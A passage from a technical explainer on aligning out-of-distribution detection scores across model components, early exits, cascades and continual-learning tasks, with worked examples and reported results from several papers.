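Scaling by the median and MAD is robust to outliers because it ignores the tails, but this means two components can have the same median and MAD and still reject very different shares of ID inputs at a low threshold. The method also fails when more than half of the calibration scores are identical, because the MAD is then zero. This can happen when rounding turns many MSPs into exactly 1.

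### Dividing by a high quantile

If only the threshold matters, it can be better to align the components at that point than at the center of their distributions. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion*, do this for the inspection of manufactured products. Their detector has five components, four that compare an image's appearance with normal images and one that counts parts. Each produces an anomaly score that is never negative, with a higher value meaning more anomalous. They divide it by the 99th percentile of that component's scores on held-out normal images:

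aligned anomaly score = anomaly score / 99th percentile of normal scores.

A threshold of 1 then flags about 1% of normal images in every component, whatever the shape of its score distribution. Setting this scale requires enough normal images to estimate a point far out in the tail.

The division also needs a meaningful zero. In this detector, zero means no measured deviation from the normal images, but the zero of an energy score is arbitrary. Since low energy scores are the suspicious ones, the corresponding step for A and B is to divide by the 5th percentile of each component's ID scores, 8.71 for A and 5.36 for B. Both components then reject 5% of their ID inputs at a threshold of 1. Their rates are still fairly close at 0.9, where A rejects 1.9% and B 1.5%. But if A's logits were all 20 higher, its 5th percentile would be 28.71, and it would reject only 0.1% at 0.9. A negative percentile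 would reverse the ranking. Subtracting the percentile instead avoids both problems, although the components' rejection rates still differ at other thresholds if their scores have different spreads.

### A temperature for each component

Components can also differ in confidence. Temperature scaling gives each component the temperature T that minimizes the usual training loss on held-out ID inputs. Unlike the other transformations, it requires labels. If one classifier's logits are twice those of another, its fitted T will be twice as large, and scaling will give both the same softmax probabilities.

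The transformation makes the MSP a better estimate of the chance that a prediction is correct, but it does not necessarily align the components' ID scores. If the estimates are right, a component's average MSP on ID inputs equals its accuracy, so the average is 0.95 for a component with 95% accuracy and 0.70 for one with 70% accuracy. A common threshold will usually reject a larger share of ID inputs from the less accurate component. That is desirable if the detector should also catch classification mistakes, but not if the aim is to reject the same share of ID inputs from each component.

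Fitting a temperature does not remove a constant shift in the energy score, although it divides the shift by T if the score uses the scaled logits. AUROC needs to be checked again after any change of temperature. A builder who uses temperature scaling should still align the scores by one of the other methods.

### Converting scores to p-values

A p-value replaces a score with its rank among ID scores. If 3% of a component's ID inputs score no higher than the current input, the p-value is 0.03. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multitesting-based Layer-wise Feature Fusion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for continuous scores, the p-values of ID inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and uses this to compare the layers of a network. Flagging inputs with p-values of at most 0.05 therefore rejects 5% of ID inputs for each component, regardless of the level, spread or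 shape of its scores.

The true distribution of ID scores is unknown, so the p-value has to be estimated from a calibration set. Dadalto and colleagues use the share of calibration scores that are no higher than the new one. With a small set, this share is too low. If there are 19 calibration scores, a new ID input has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring below all of them and receiving a p-value of 0. A detector meant to reject 1% of ID inputs would then reject 5%.

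The conformal p-value corrects this by counting the new input as well. For n calibration scores,

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at or below the new score) / (n + 1).

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, state the guarantee. If the new input is ID, then for any t between 0 and 1,

probability that p ≤ t is at most t.

This guarantee holds for a calibration set of any size and for scores with any distribution. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking, so p is equally likely to be 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1) and so on up to 1. With n = 30, p ≤ 0.05 only if the new score is the lowest of all 31, which has a 3.2% probability. Ties can only raise p, so they do not break the guarantee.

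With n calibration points, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). For 19 points this is 0.05, so a rule that flags p < 0.05 will never flag anything, while a rule that flags p ≤ 0.05 will flag inputs that score below all 19 points. A false-alarm rate of 1% requires at least 99 calibration points for each component. All inputs below the lowest calibration score receive the same p-value, so it can't distinguish among the most suspicious inputs.

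The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration inputs and the new ID input is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. *ConfHit* (2026) also requires that the score function was not trained on the calibration data. Training images usually have higher scores than new ID images because the network has fitted them, so calibrating on them would make new ID inputs look more unusual than they are. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so it may not hold for a particular set.

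If the calibration set mixes components, exchangeability does not guarantee the false-alarm rate of each one. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) points out that earlier work on conformal p-values for classifiers assumed that all inputs come from a single ID distribution. If we pool the raw ID scores of A and B and compute one set of p-values from them, the overall false-alarm rate will be 5% as promised. But this is the same rule as the single raw threshold, so it rejects about 10% of B's ID inputs and almost none of A's. Each component needs its own calibration scores, from the kind of ID inputs it will receive.

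Fitting a smooth distribution to the ID scores avoids the minimum p-value of 1/(n + 1). *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (Kirchheim and Ortmeier, 2025) does this to map different detectors' scores to a range from 0 to 1. For a score of 4 from component A, a fitted normal distribution gives a p-value of 0.00003. The conformal formula would need more than 30,000 calibration points to give a p-value that small. But fitted p-values are accurate only if the distribution fits well in the tail. For the component with a long tail toward low scores, the true p-value at four standard deviations below the mean is 0.0067, about 200 times as large as a normal distribution implies. Fitted p-values also lack the conformal guarantee.

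### Aligned scores and separate thresholds

Once each component has an aligned score, applying one threshold to it is equivalent to giving each component its own threshold on the original score. If h is a strictly increasing transformation, h(score) exceeds a threshold τ exactly when the score exceeds the value that h maps to τ. For a component with ID mean μ and standard deviation σ, the equivalent raw thresholds are:

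- **Mean subtraction:** μ + τ. In the example, τ = −2.61 gives 9.39 for A and 4.39 for B.
- **z-score:** μ + τσ. With τ = −1.645, this gives the original separate thresholds of 8.71 and 5.36.
- **Division by a positive quantile Q:** τQ.
- **p-value:** the score below which a share τ of the component's ID scores lie.

A conformal p-value rises in steps as the component's score rises, but flagging inputs with p ≤ τ is equivalent to setting a cutoff at one of its calibration scores. Temperature scaling, however, can reorder the inputs, so there may be no equivalent threshold on the original score.

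Conversely, any set of separate thresholds becomes a single threshold of 0 if we subtract each component's threshold from its scores. A builder who knows the ID acceptance rate in advance can therefore skip the alignment and store one raw threshold per component. Alignment is more useful when the rate may change, because one number moves all the thresholds together. The transformation determines how far each one moves. Raising τ by 1 raises both raw thresholds by 1 under mean subtraction, while under the z-score it raises A's by 2 and B's by 1.

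The same reasoning can apply within a component. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* gives each predicted class its own threshold, in effect treating one classifier as K components. This could correct for lower scores on rare classes, but it splits the calibration data among the K classes.

### What matching the ID scores cannot do

P-values equalize the share of ID inputs that each component rejects. They do not necessarily minimize the number of OOD inputs that the whole detector accepts, because that number also depends on the scores that OOD inputs get.

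Consider the single raw threshold of 5.71 again. At that score, A's OOD inputs are about 138 times as dense as its ID inputs, while B's are only 0.53 times as dense. Raising A's threshold slightly would reject 138 more OOD inputs for each additional ID input. Lowering B's threshold to restore that ID input would admit only 0.53 OOD inputs. Such trades stop helping when the ratios are equal. The condition for the best thresholds is therefore that

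(share of OOD inputs going to the component × density of its OOD scores) / (share of ID inputs going to the component × density of its ID scores)

has the same value at every component's threshold. If each component receives equal shares of ID and OOD inputs, the shares cancel and the condition is simply that the likelihood ratios are equal. This assumes that the ratio rises as the score falls, as it does for A and B. Otherwise, a single cutoff on the score may not be the best rule even within one component.

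For A and B, the separate thresholds of 8.71 and 5.36 both have a ratio of 1.54, so equal ID rejection happens to be optimal. This changes if the components differ in quality. Suppose B's OOD mean is 5 instead of 4:

| Rule | ID rejected, A | ID rejected, B | OOD accepted, A | OOD accepted, B | OOD accepted overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ID rejection | 5.0% | 5.0% | 8.8% | 36.1% | 22.4% |
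| Equal likelihood ratios | 3.3% | 6.7% | 12.2% | 30.9% | 21.5% |

The improvement is less than one percentage point, and it comes from rejecting more ID inputs in the weaker component.

An uneven split of OOD inputs between components can matter more. With the original distributions, if A receives 90% of the OOD inputs but still only half of the ID inputs, the best thresholds are 9.23 for A and 4.88 for B. These reject 8.3% of A's ID inputs and 1.7% of B's. The overall OOD acceptance rate falls from 8.8% to 6.7%.

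Seo and Lim (2025), in *Integrated Communication and Binary State Detection Under Unequal Error Constraints*, give a procedure for finding such thresholds. They use a radio signal to detect whether something, such as an obstacle, is present. The transmitted symbols correspond to components, because some make detection easier than others. The procedure starts with no false alarms and allows more in small steps, up to a fixed limit. Each step adds false alarms for the symbol where they yield the most additional detections. This requires the distribution of the received signal both with and without the obstacle, which for an OOD detector means the score distributions of both ID and OOD inputs.

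Physicists searching for gravitational waves can estimate both distributions. In *Likelihood-ratio ranking of gravitational-wave candidates in a non-Gaussian background*, Biswas, Brady and colleagues (2012) prove that a fixed overall false-alarm rate requires a constant likelihood ratio along the boundary between accepted and rejected candidates. One ranking can then cover data from different sets of instruments. Biswas and colleagues assume that a signal is as likely to fall in a given set's data as background noise is, so the two probabilities cancel in the ratio.

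They tested the method by adding simulated signals to real recordings. To measure the background, they shifted one detector's recording in time so that a real wave would no longer appear in all the detectors at once. At 1.25 false alarms per year, the standard search used a signal-strength cutoff of 11.34 for every kind of candidate. The likelihood ratio raised this cutoff for the heaviest group of candidates seen by only two detectors and lowered it for all the others. With these new cutoffs, the search found more signals in total but fewer pairs of black holes.

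Biswas and colleagues knew what their signals should look like, but someone building an OOD detector often has to guess. If the guess is wrong and B, not A, receives 90% of the OOD inputs, the thresholds of 9.23 and 4.88 accept 17.5% of them, twice as many as equal ID rejection does. Equal ID rejection is safer without good evidence about the OOD inputs and which components will receive them.

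## When each input is scored by one of several classifiers

In an early-exit network, two inputs may get their OOD scores from classifiers at different depths. Lin and colleagues' MOOD chooses an exit for each image based on its compressed file size and adjusts the scores so that one threshold can be used for every exit.

### Choosing an exit by file size

MOOD uses MSDNet, a convolutional image network, with five exits. It handles each image as follows:

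1. Compress the image without loss, as a PNG file, and measure the file size.
2. Divide this size by that of the largest compressed ID image.
3. Multiply by five and round up to get the number of the exit. Anything above five goes to exit 5.
4. Run the network as far as that exit and compute the adjusted energy score there.
5. Flag the image if the score is below the shared threshold. Otherwise, return the class that this exit predicts.

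Suppose the largest compressed ID image takes 3,000 bytes. A typical handwritten digit from MNIST takes 456 bytes, which gives 0.76, so it leaves at exit 1. A typical house number from SVHN takes 1,736 bytes and leaves at exit 3, and a typical CIFAR-10 photograph takes 2,271 bytes and leaves at exit 4. Compression takes less than half a millisecond, compared with 20 milliseconds for the network.

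Most early-exit networks instead stop processing an input as soon as a classifier is confident enough. Lin and colleagues consider this unsuitable for OOD detection because the network was not trained on OOD data, and its deeper, more confident exits do not always detect such data better. Unlike confidence, file size does not depend on the network.

### The adjusted energy score

The adjusted energy score is the energy score minus the exit's mean on ID inputs. Since the energy score at exit i equals log pᵢ(x) + log Zᵢ, where Zᵢ is that exit's normalizing constant, the adjusted score is

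(log pᵢ(x) + log Zᵢ) − (mean log pᵢ + log Zᵢ) = log pᵢ(x) − mean log pᵢ.

The unknown constant cancels, so nobody has to compute it. Differences in spread between exits remain, as with any mean subtraction.

A user should estimate the mean on a calibration set, not on the test set as Lin and colleagues suggest. The calibration set should go through the same exit rule, so that each exit's mean and standard deviation come only from the images that leave there. This matters because the formula averages over all ID inputs, but exit 1 scores only images that compress well, and their typical energy score may be different.

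Some exits may receive very few calibration images. With only ten at exit 1, the standard error of the mean is about a third of the scores' standard deviation. It may then be better to use the scores that all calibration images get at that exit, or to send its inputs to the next exit.

### What the adjustment gained

Lin and colleagues tried four scores with the same network and the same choice of exits. The figures are averages over ten OOD datasets:

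| Score | FPR95, CIFAR-10 | FPR95, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 50.01% | 73.36% | 89.84% | 79.74% |
| ODIN | 29.06% | 56.88% | 90.65% | 85.48% |
| Energy | 30.09% | 60.41% | 90.70% | 84.33% |
| Adjusted energy | 28.34% | 57.09% | 91.29% | 85.07% |

Subtracting a constant at each exit doesn't change how inputs rank within that exit, so the whole difference between the last two rows comes from comparisons across exits. The adjustment lowered FPR95 by 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100, and raised AUROC by less than one point on each. FPR95 varied between repeated runs by about half a point on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 on CIFAR-100, so the gain is probably real but small. Using the energy score instead of the MSP had a much larger effect, lowering FPR95 by 20 points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100 before any adjustment. The comparison doesn't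 include z-scores, so it doesn't show how much correcting the spread would add.

### Results at fixed exits

A simpler alternative is to send every image to the same exit, which removes the need to align any scores. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, the results were:

| Exit | Computation | AUROC | FPR95 | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 77.7% | 70.8% | 65.4% |
| 2 | 49% | 83.1% | 57.2% | 71.2% |
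| 3 | 66% | 84.7% | 57.8% | 74.3% |
| 4 | 84% | 85.3% | 57.1% | 75.1% |
| 5 | 100% | 84.5% | 59.2% | 75.4% |
| MOOD | 76% | 85.1% | 57.1% | 75.3% |

MOOD matches exit 4 with somewhat less computation. Always stopping at exit 2 would give a practically equal FPR95 with half the computation of the full network, but exit 2 classifies ID images less accurately. On CIFAR-10, MOOD's FPR95 is 28.3%. Its advantage over the last exit is uncertain because the paper gives that exit's FPR95 as 33.6% in one table and 30.0% in another.

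The savings in computation reach 71% on the simplest OOD dataset. The average over all ten OOD datasets is 22% according to the text, but 24% when calculated from the table. A deployed classifier would probably save less, because it mostly receives ID inputs, which tend to exit at later classifiers. CIFAR images compress to about 2,250 bytes on average, compared with about 1,740 for images in the OOD datasets, and less compressible images exit later.

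Lin and colleagues also describe a direct relationship between an image's complexity and the best exit for it, but their detailed results offer little support for this. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the best fixed exit by AUROC was the last one for MNIST, the simplest dataset, and exit 2 for iSUN and resized LSUN, the two most complex. On iSUN, FPR95 was 23.8% at exit 2 but 38.8% with MOOD, which sends complex images to late exits. The main reason to choose exits by file size is therefore the computation it saves.

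Results can depend heavily on the alignment, as they do on MNIST. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, MOOD's FPR95 on MNIST was 0.4%, compared with 14.5% at exit 1, where most digits leave, and at least 4.1% at every other exit. The improvement must come from comparing digits at exit 1 with photographs at later exits. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, MOOD's FPR95 was 57.7%, while sending every input to exit 3 gave 24.9%. Any such system therefore needs to be compared with its own fixed exits, separately for each OOD dataset.

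Aligning scores across exits cannot fix an exit whose score ranks ID and OOD inputs in reverse. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) computes energy scores from the intermediate layers of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Some layers detected OOD inputs better than the final logits did, but some of the best layers reversed the order, with OOD inputs scoring where ID inputs should. Subtracting a mean does not change that order. The score's sign has to be flipped, and some OOD examples are needed to find this out.

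The energy score can also perform poorly on intermediate layers. In *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025), it averaged 39% AUROC on the intermediate layers of a ResNet, compared with 91% for MCM, a softmax score designed for models that match images with text.

### Flagging at the first rejection

Lin and colleagues also tested a greedy rule. The image passes through the exits in order, and the detector flags it as OOD at the first exit where its adjusted energy score falls below that exit's threshold, which is set to accept 95% of ID images. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 rose from 57.09% to 66.35%, which is worse than the 60.78% from choosing exits at random.

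An ID image now has to pass five tests instead of one, so the detector rejects more than 5% of ID images. Accepting 95% again requires lower thresholds, which make every exit catch fewer OOD images. The report that the greedy rule accepts 66% of OOD images only makes sense if the thresholds were lowered. At the original thresholds, any OOD image the rule accepts must also pass exit 4, which accepts only 57.1% of OOD images.

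Exit 1, the weakest, is especially harmful because it causes as many false alarms as the other exits but catches fewer OOD images. The greedy rule also saves no computation on accepted images, which have to pass through the whole network.

### Routing by energy in a cascade

In a cascade of separate models, a small model processes every input first and passes the hard ones to a large model. Akbari and Banitalebi-Dehkordi (2021) make this decision with the small model's energy score in *EBJR*. They use the small model's answer if the score is at least a threshold t, and the large model's answer otherwise. They reason that a low score means a low density under the small model's training distribution. Ordinary training does not guarantee this, so the method has to be judged by its results.

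They set t where the score distribution of inputs that suit the small model crosses that of inputs that need the large one. This gave thresholds of 12.0 for CIFAR-10, 15.0 for CIFAR-100 and 15.5 for ImageNet, each with a different small model. On CIFAR-10, the small model kept about 70% of the images and classified 99% of those correctly. By the paper's cost formula, this takes about half the computation of always using the large model, although the figure in the text is a third.

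On Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 256 classes, routing by energy matched the large model's accuracy with half the large model's computation. Matching it took about 60% when routing by entropy and about 70% when routing by the MSP.

Akbari, Banitalebi-Dehkordi and Zhang (2022) extend the method to language models in *E-LANG*. They mainly use T5, which has an encoder that reads the text and a decoder that writes the answer. They freeze the small model's encoder and train one extra linear layer on top of it to predict the class. They compute the energy score from this layer, so the system can route an input before running the small decoder. For translation, where the output is a sequence of words, they average the energy scores over the words.

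On six language tasks from the GLUE benchmark, the average results were:

| Routing score | Computation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None, always the large model | 100% | 89.5% |
| Random | 71% | 88.9% |
| MSP | 46% | 89.6% |
| Entropy | 47% | 89.6% |
| Energy | 40% | 89.7% |

All three scores are clearly better than random routing, but it is doubtful that energy is better than the other two. Five of the six tasks have only two classes. With two classes, entropy falls exactly when the MSP rises, so both scores rank the inputs identically and can produce the same routing. Yet on QNLI and MRPC, both two-class tasks, the reported computation differs. It is 42% with the MSP and 31% with entropy on QNLI, and 16% with the MSP and 26% with entropy on MRPC. These differences must come from where the thresholds were set, and they are larger than the average advantage of energy.

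### Why the routing threshold does not carry over

Reusing t as the OOD threshold for the large model can fail, even though both are cutoffs on an energy score, partly because the large model's scores may be at a different level. If its ID scores average 25, for example, a threshold of 12 may flag nothing.

Aligning the scores would not make the routing threshold t suitable for OOD detection. The threshold separates inputs that the small model can handle from those it can't, and many that it can't handle are ordinary ID inputs. In the CIFAR-10 cascade, about 30% of ID images fell below t, so using t as the small model's OOD threshold would wrongly flag them all as OOD.

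The large model also receives only the inputs that the small model passes on, which are not a typical sample. Suppose the small model handles 70% of ID inputs and 20% of OOD inputs itself, and only the large model can flag anything. Of every 100 ID inputs, 30 then reach the large model, and it can reject 5 of them, or 16.7%, if the cascade is to accept 95% of ID inputs overall. Its threshold should therefore be set on ID calibration inputs that the small model passed on, with a target rejection rate of 16.7% instead of 5%.

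Even a perfect large model could not bring the OOD acceptance rate below 20% in this example, because it never receives the OOD inputs that the small model keeps. *WebOverlay* (2026) measured a loss of this kind in a system that finds pop-up overlays on web pages. A lightweight detector decided which of 2,364 pages to send to the main model. When it sent 63% of the pages, the system lost 21% of the true overlays. Reducing that loss to 5% required sending 89% of the pages. The small model's score must therefore be good at detecting OOD inputs too, or the cascade needs a separate OOD check before accepting the small model's answer.

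The small model can also flag the clearest cases. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (2025) studies language models that may decline to answer, and uses the small models' confidence to predict when the large one would decline. These predictions were often precise when they covered only a small share of the cases. In the paper's example, the large model declines 30% of queries and the small models catch a fifth of these in advance. This cuts the cost by 6.75% and raises the share of declined queries to 31.5%.

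### Calibrated confidence as a shared threshold

Recent work on early exits and cascades mostly uses the MSP or another confidence score to keep accuracy high with little computation. *Beyond Greedy Exits* (2025) notes that existing methods apply one global threshold to every exit. In *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make such a threshold mean the same thing for each model by calibrating each one with temperature scaling on held-out data. They set the threshold to the large model's accuracy on the same data. If that accuracy is 80%, the small model answers whenever its calibrated MSP is at least 0.80.

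This threshold carries over to a new small model if the new model has its own fitted temperature and the large model and its cost stay the same. The accuracy on accepted inputs is at least τ − ε/q, where τ is the threshold, ε the average calibration error and q the share of inputs accepted. With τ = 0.8, ε = 0.02 and q = 0.5, at least 76% of the accepted answers are correct. On ImageNet, the cascade reached 80.35% accuracy, compared with 80.59% for the large model alone, and used 55% of the large model's computation.

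The guarantee holds for data like the calibration data. An OOD input has no correct class, so a temperature fitted on ID labels does not indicate how confident the model will be on it. *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (2024), which maps each exit's confidence to its accuracy on held-out data, acknowledges that its method does not handle OOD data well. Zhang and colleagues report better results than the large model on an "OOD" test set of wildlife photographs, but those photographs show known species at new camera locations, so they would count as ID here.

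Calibrating every exit may not be the best way to decide where an input should stop. In *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks*, Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025) consider an image that no exit can classify correctly. A calibrated network has low confidence in it at every exit, so it runs every layer without getting a better answer. They propose stopping if the current exit is right or if no later exit would be. A small extra network at each exit learns to predict this from the class probabilities so far.

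On CIFAR-100 with MSDNet, at a quarter of the full computation, accuracy was 71.4% without calibration, 71.9% with it and 73.3% with the new rule. At three quarters, the three accuracies were within 0.2 points of each other. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) applies similar reasoning to cascades. Its method passes an input to the large model only if the small model is probably wrong and the large one probably right.

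An OOD input is the extreme case of an image that no exit can classify. Under either rule, it should ideally stop immediately, like a very easy ID input. As a stopping score improves, it therefore becomes less able to distinguish these two kinds of input, so the detector needs a separate OOD score at the exit where the input stops.

### When the inputs change

A routing threshold may suit one kind of input and not another, even for the same model. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) examines a language model that can produce a token using half of its layers. The confidence threshold needed for 90% of these early tokens to be among the full model's likely outputs ranged from 0.30 to 0.98 across seven kinds of text. Chinese text required the highest threshold, so a single threshold that met the 90% target for all seven had to be 0.98. At that threshold, only 50% of arithmetic tokens exited early,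 although 96% could have done so with a threshold chosen for arithmetic.

*LYNX* (2025), which decides when a reasoning model can stop, also calls fixed exit thresholds brittle. It sets its own thresholds by conformal calibration on mathematical problems and reuses them for other tasks. This worked well in its tests, but the conformal guarantee does not cover tasks that differ from the calibration data.

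Lower image quality can disrupt routing in a less obvious way. Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026), in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, tested a cascade with a fixed MSP threshold of 0.7. They had trained the small model with *Gatekeeper* (2025), a method that lowers its confidence on inputs it gets wrong. One might expect degraded images to lower confidence and send more inputs to the large model. When blur, noise or snow increased gradually over a sequence of images, the opposite happened:

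| | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, degraded | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed to the large model | 50.5% | 34–39% | 78.7% | 59–62% |
| Accuracy of the cascade | 92.2% | 80–85% | 74.4% | 51–59% |

The predictions also changed less from one image to the next, so the cascade looked more stable while making more mistakes. All these images belong to known classes, so they still count as ID. But the large model now receives a different selection of them, so an OOD threshold calibrated on the clean images it used to receive may no longer accept the intended share.

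## When the highest of several heads or models decides

Early exits and cascades take each input's OOD score from one classifier. Several heads or models can also split the classes between them, with one covering animals and another vehicles, for example. Each then scores every input, and the highest score determines both which one classifies the input and whether the detector flags it. If one head's scores run too high, it will classify inputs that belong to other heads, and its scores can also make those inputs indistinguishable from OOD ones.

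### Two heads with different baselines

Suppose head A covers animals and head B covers vehicles, with these typical energy scores:

| Input | Head A | Head B | Highest | Head that answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 8 | 12 | 12 | B |
| Vehicle | 3 | 18 | 18 | B |
| OOD | 3 | 12 | 12 | B |

Each head works well by itself. A scores animals 5 points above everything else, and B scores vehicles 6 points above everything else. But B's score for an animal is higher than A's, so the system labels the animal as a vehicle. No threshold on the highest score can separate animals from OOD inputs either, because that score is 12 for both.

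Subtracting each head's mean score on its own ID inputs, 8 for A and 18 for B, solves both problems:

| Input | Head A | Head B | Highest | Head that answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 0 | −6 | 0 | A |
| Vehicle | −5 | 0 | 0 | B |
| OOD | −5 | −6 | −5 | None, if the threshold is −3 |

If every score varies independently around these values with a standard deviation of 2, AUROC for animals against OOD inputs rises from 51% to 95%. For vehicles it falls from 98% to 95%, because an OOD input can now get a high score from either head.

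Adding heads makes OOD inputs harder to detect when the highest score decides, even if the heads are well aligned. If an OOD input has a 5% chance of passing the threshold on each of ten independent heads, its highest score will pass about 40% of the time.

### How scores drift as classes are added

Baselines often diverge in continual learning, where a network learns its classes in batches, called tasks, and loses access to most of the earlier training data. Each task adds new logits to the output layer, and at test time the network receives images without task labels.

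Each task's group of logits acts as a head. Let Eₜ be the log-sum-exp of the logits of task t. With N tasks, the ordinary energy score over all classes is

energy score = log(exp(E₁) + … + exp(E_N)).

The ordinary energy score is at least as high as the largest Eₜ and exceeds it by at most log N for N tasks, or 1.6 for five tasks. It therefore behaves much like the maximum over heads, even though the network has a single output layer.

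ElAraby and colleagues tracked this score in a network that learned CIFAR-10 in five tasks of two classes each. They trained it with iCaRL, which stores a few old images and keeps training on them. The mean energy score of the first task's images fell from about 18 after that task to about 6 after the last one, when OOD images scored between 6 and 8. Accuracy on the first task stayed high, but AUROC for its images fell by 35 percentage points.

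Training on new classes raises their logits relative to those of the old classes. The stored images help keep the old classes' logits in the right order but do not hold them at a fixed level, so the energy scores can drift while the predictions stay correct.

Monitoring accuracy may therefore miss a loss of OOD detection. Across several continual learning methods, ElAraby and colleagues found that changes in a network's features correlated strongly with lost accuracy (r = 0.88) but not significantly with lost OOD detection (r = 0.37). The correlation with lost OOD detection could still be real, since a comparison of a few methods can easily miss a moderate correlation.

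### Correcting each task before taking the maximum

Their correction method, TOOD, leaves the network unchanged:

1. Compute Eₜ separately for each task.
2. After the network learns a new task, run stored images from every task through it. For each task, record the mean of Eₜ on that task's own images, or the median and median absolute deviation (MAD).
3. Align each Eₜ with the most recent task, N. The mean-shift version uses Eₜ + (mean_N − meanₜ). The median-based version uses (Eₜ − medianₜ) × MAD_N/MADₜ + median_N.
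4. Use the highest aligned Eₜ as the OOD score.

If the first task's mean is 6 and the latest task's is 18, the mean shift adds 12 to E₁ for every input. Aligning to a different task would only change the units of the final score, and in tests it changed AUROC by at most 0.015 percentage points.

TOOD can change AUROC, unlike a single increasing transformation of all scores. It corrects each task differently before taking the maximum, so the ranking of two inputs can reverse if their highest scores come from different tasks. In the two-head example, the animal and the OOD input both score 12 before the correction. Afterwards, the animal scores 0 and the OOD input scores −5.

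The correction raises an old task's energy as much for OOD inputs as for ID inputs. It therefore helps only if OOD inputs activate each task less strongly than that task's own images do. It also makes an OOD image that closely resembles an old class more likely to be accepted as ID.

TOOD requires a record of which classes arrived together, but not of which task a test image belongs to. The groups can be smaller than the actual tasks, since AUROC fell by only half a point on average when ElAraby and colleagues split each task's classes further.

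The method also needs few stored images. With five tasks, results became stable at 50 to 100 images in total, or 10 to 20 per task. However, the network has trained on these images, so their scores are probably too high and the correction for old tasks is probably too small. Held-out images would avoid this.

### What the correction gained

ElAraby and colleagues tested TOOD with five learners. Like iCaRL, DER trains on stored images. BiC and WA correct the output layer's bias toward new classes, and LwF trains the network to reproduce its earlier outputs. The CIFAR-10 results below are AUROCs averaged over the tasks, the stages of training, and near and far OOD data:

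| Learner | MSP | Energy | TOOD, mean shift | TOOD, median-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 63.0% | 65.9% | 66.5% | 66.4% |
| BiC | 68.3% | 67.2% | 71.6% | 70.6% |
| DER | 69.0% | 61.2% | 69.3% | 68.6% |
| WA | 74.2% | 78.1% | 78.3% | 78.2% |
| LwF | 66.3% | 72.2% | 73.2% | 73.0% |

The largest gain was with DER, where the mean shift raised AUROC from 61.2% to 69.3%. But the MSP reached 69.0% without any correction, so TOOD mainly brought the energy score up to the MSP's level. TOOD did have a better FPR95, at 68.3% compared with 71.1% for the MSP and 74.1% for the uncorrected energy score. On CIFAR-100 with iCaRL, the MSP had a higher AUROC (61.5%) than either version of TOOD (58.4% and 58.9%).

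Alignment produced only part of the gain. The main results also include a term that adds half the gap between the two highest aligned energies to the score, on the reasoning that an ID image should stand out in one task. This term added 2.4 points for DER and 0.9 for iCaRL but lowered BiC's result by 1.1.

With iCaRL, the average gain was only 0.6 points, although TOOD recovered most of the 35 points lost on first-task images. One reason may be that the average includes early stages of training, when there is little drift to correct. Results on images from newer tasks may also have worsened, as they did for the vehicles in the example.

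WA and BiC already correct their output layers, so they should have less to gain. WA gained 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and lost 0.2 on CIFAR-100, but BiC gained 4.4 points on CIFAR-10.

The gains also vary with the network and the number of tasks. In a single run on ImageNet with 100 tasks, the mean shift raised AUROC from 59.2% to 65.2% for BiC but lowered it from 70.1% to 65.7% for WA. The paper calls WA's change marginal, although it is 4.4 points. On CIFAR-100 with a vision transformer, the median-based version raised WA from 60.9% to 68.3% and left DER almost unchanged. The choice of learner is therefore a poor predictor of whether the correction will help. A builder should compare the tasks' mean energies on held-out images, then check detection with and without the correction.

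Subtracting the right level matters more than matching the spread. The mean shift, which doesn't change the spread, matched or slightly beat the median-based version on CIFAR-10. ElAraby and colleagues also tried dividing each task's energy by its standard deviation without recentering it. Averaged over the five learners and both CIFAR datasets, this lowered AUROC by 3.6 points, while TOOD raised it by 3.1.

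Rescaling alone can do harm because the zero point of an energy score is arbitrary. Suppose one task's images have a mean energy of 8 and a standard deviation of 1, and another's have a mean of 18 and a standard deviation of 3. Dividing each task's scores by its standard deviation changes the means to 8 and 6. The first task now has the higher baseline, so choosing the highest score assigns it inputs that belong to the second.

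### What recentering cannot repair

New classes also occupy parts of the feature space that used to be empty. In the CIFAR-10 run, the median distance from an OOD image to the nearest ID image in feature space fell from 2.20 to 1.59 as the network learned all five tasks. ElAraby and colleagues call this manifold crowding. If an OOD image and an ID image have nearly the same features, they have nearly the same logits, so no adjustment to the logits can separate them reliably.

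To study the two problems separately, the researchers built artificial data with 16 classes, each a cluster of points on a sphere, and placed the OOD points at the center. A small network learned two classes at a time. With well-separated clusters, the latest task's energy rose about 18 points above the first task's, and TOOD improved AUROC by up to 5.1 points over the first five tasks. When the clusters overlapped, AUROC fell to about 50% and TOOD recovered essentially none of the loss.

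Applying the same kind of correction to a detector that measures distances between features lowered its AUROC on the CIFAR datasets by 0.76 points on average. Crowding has to be addressed during training, for example by keeping the classes apart.

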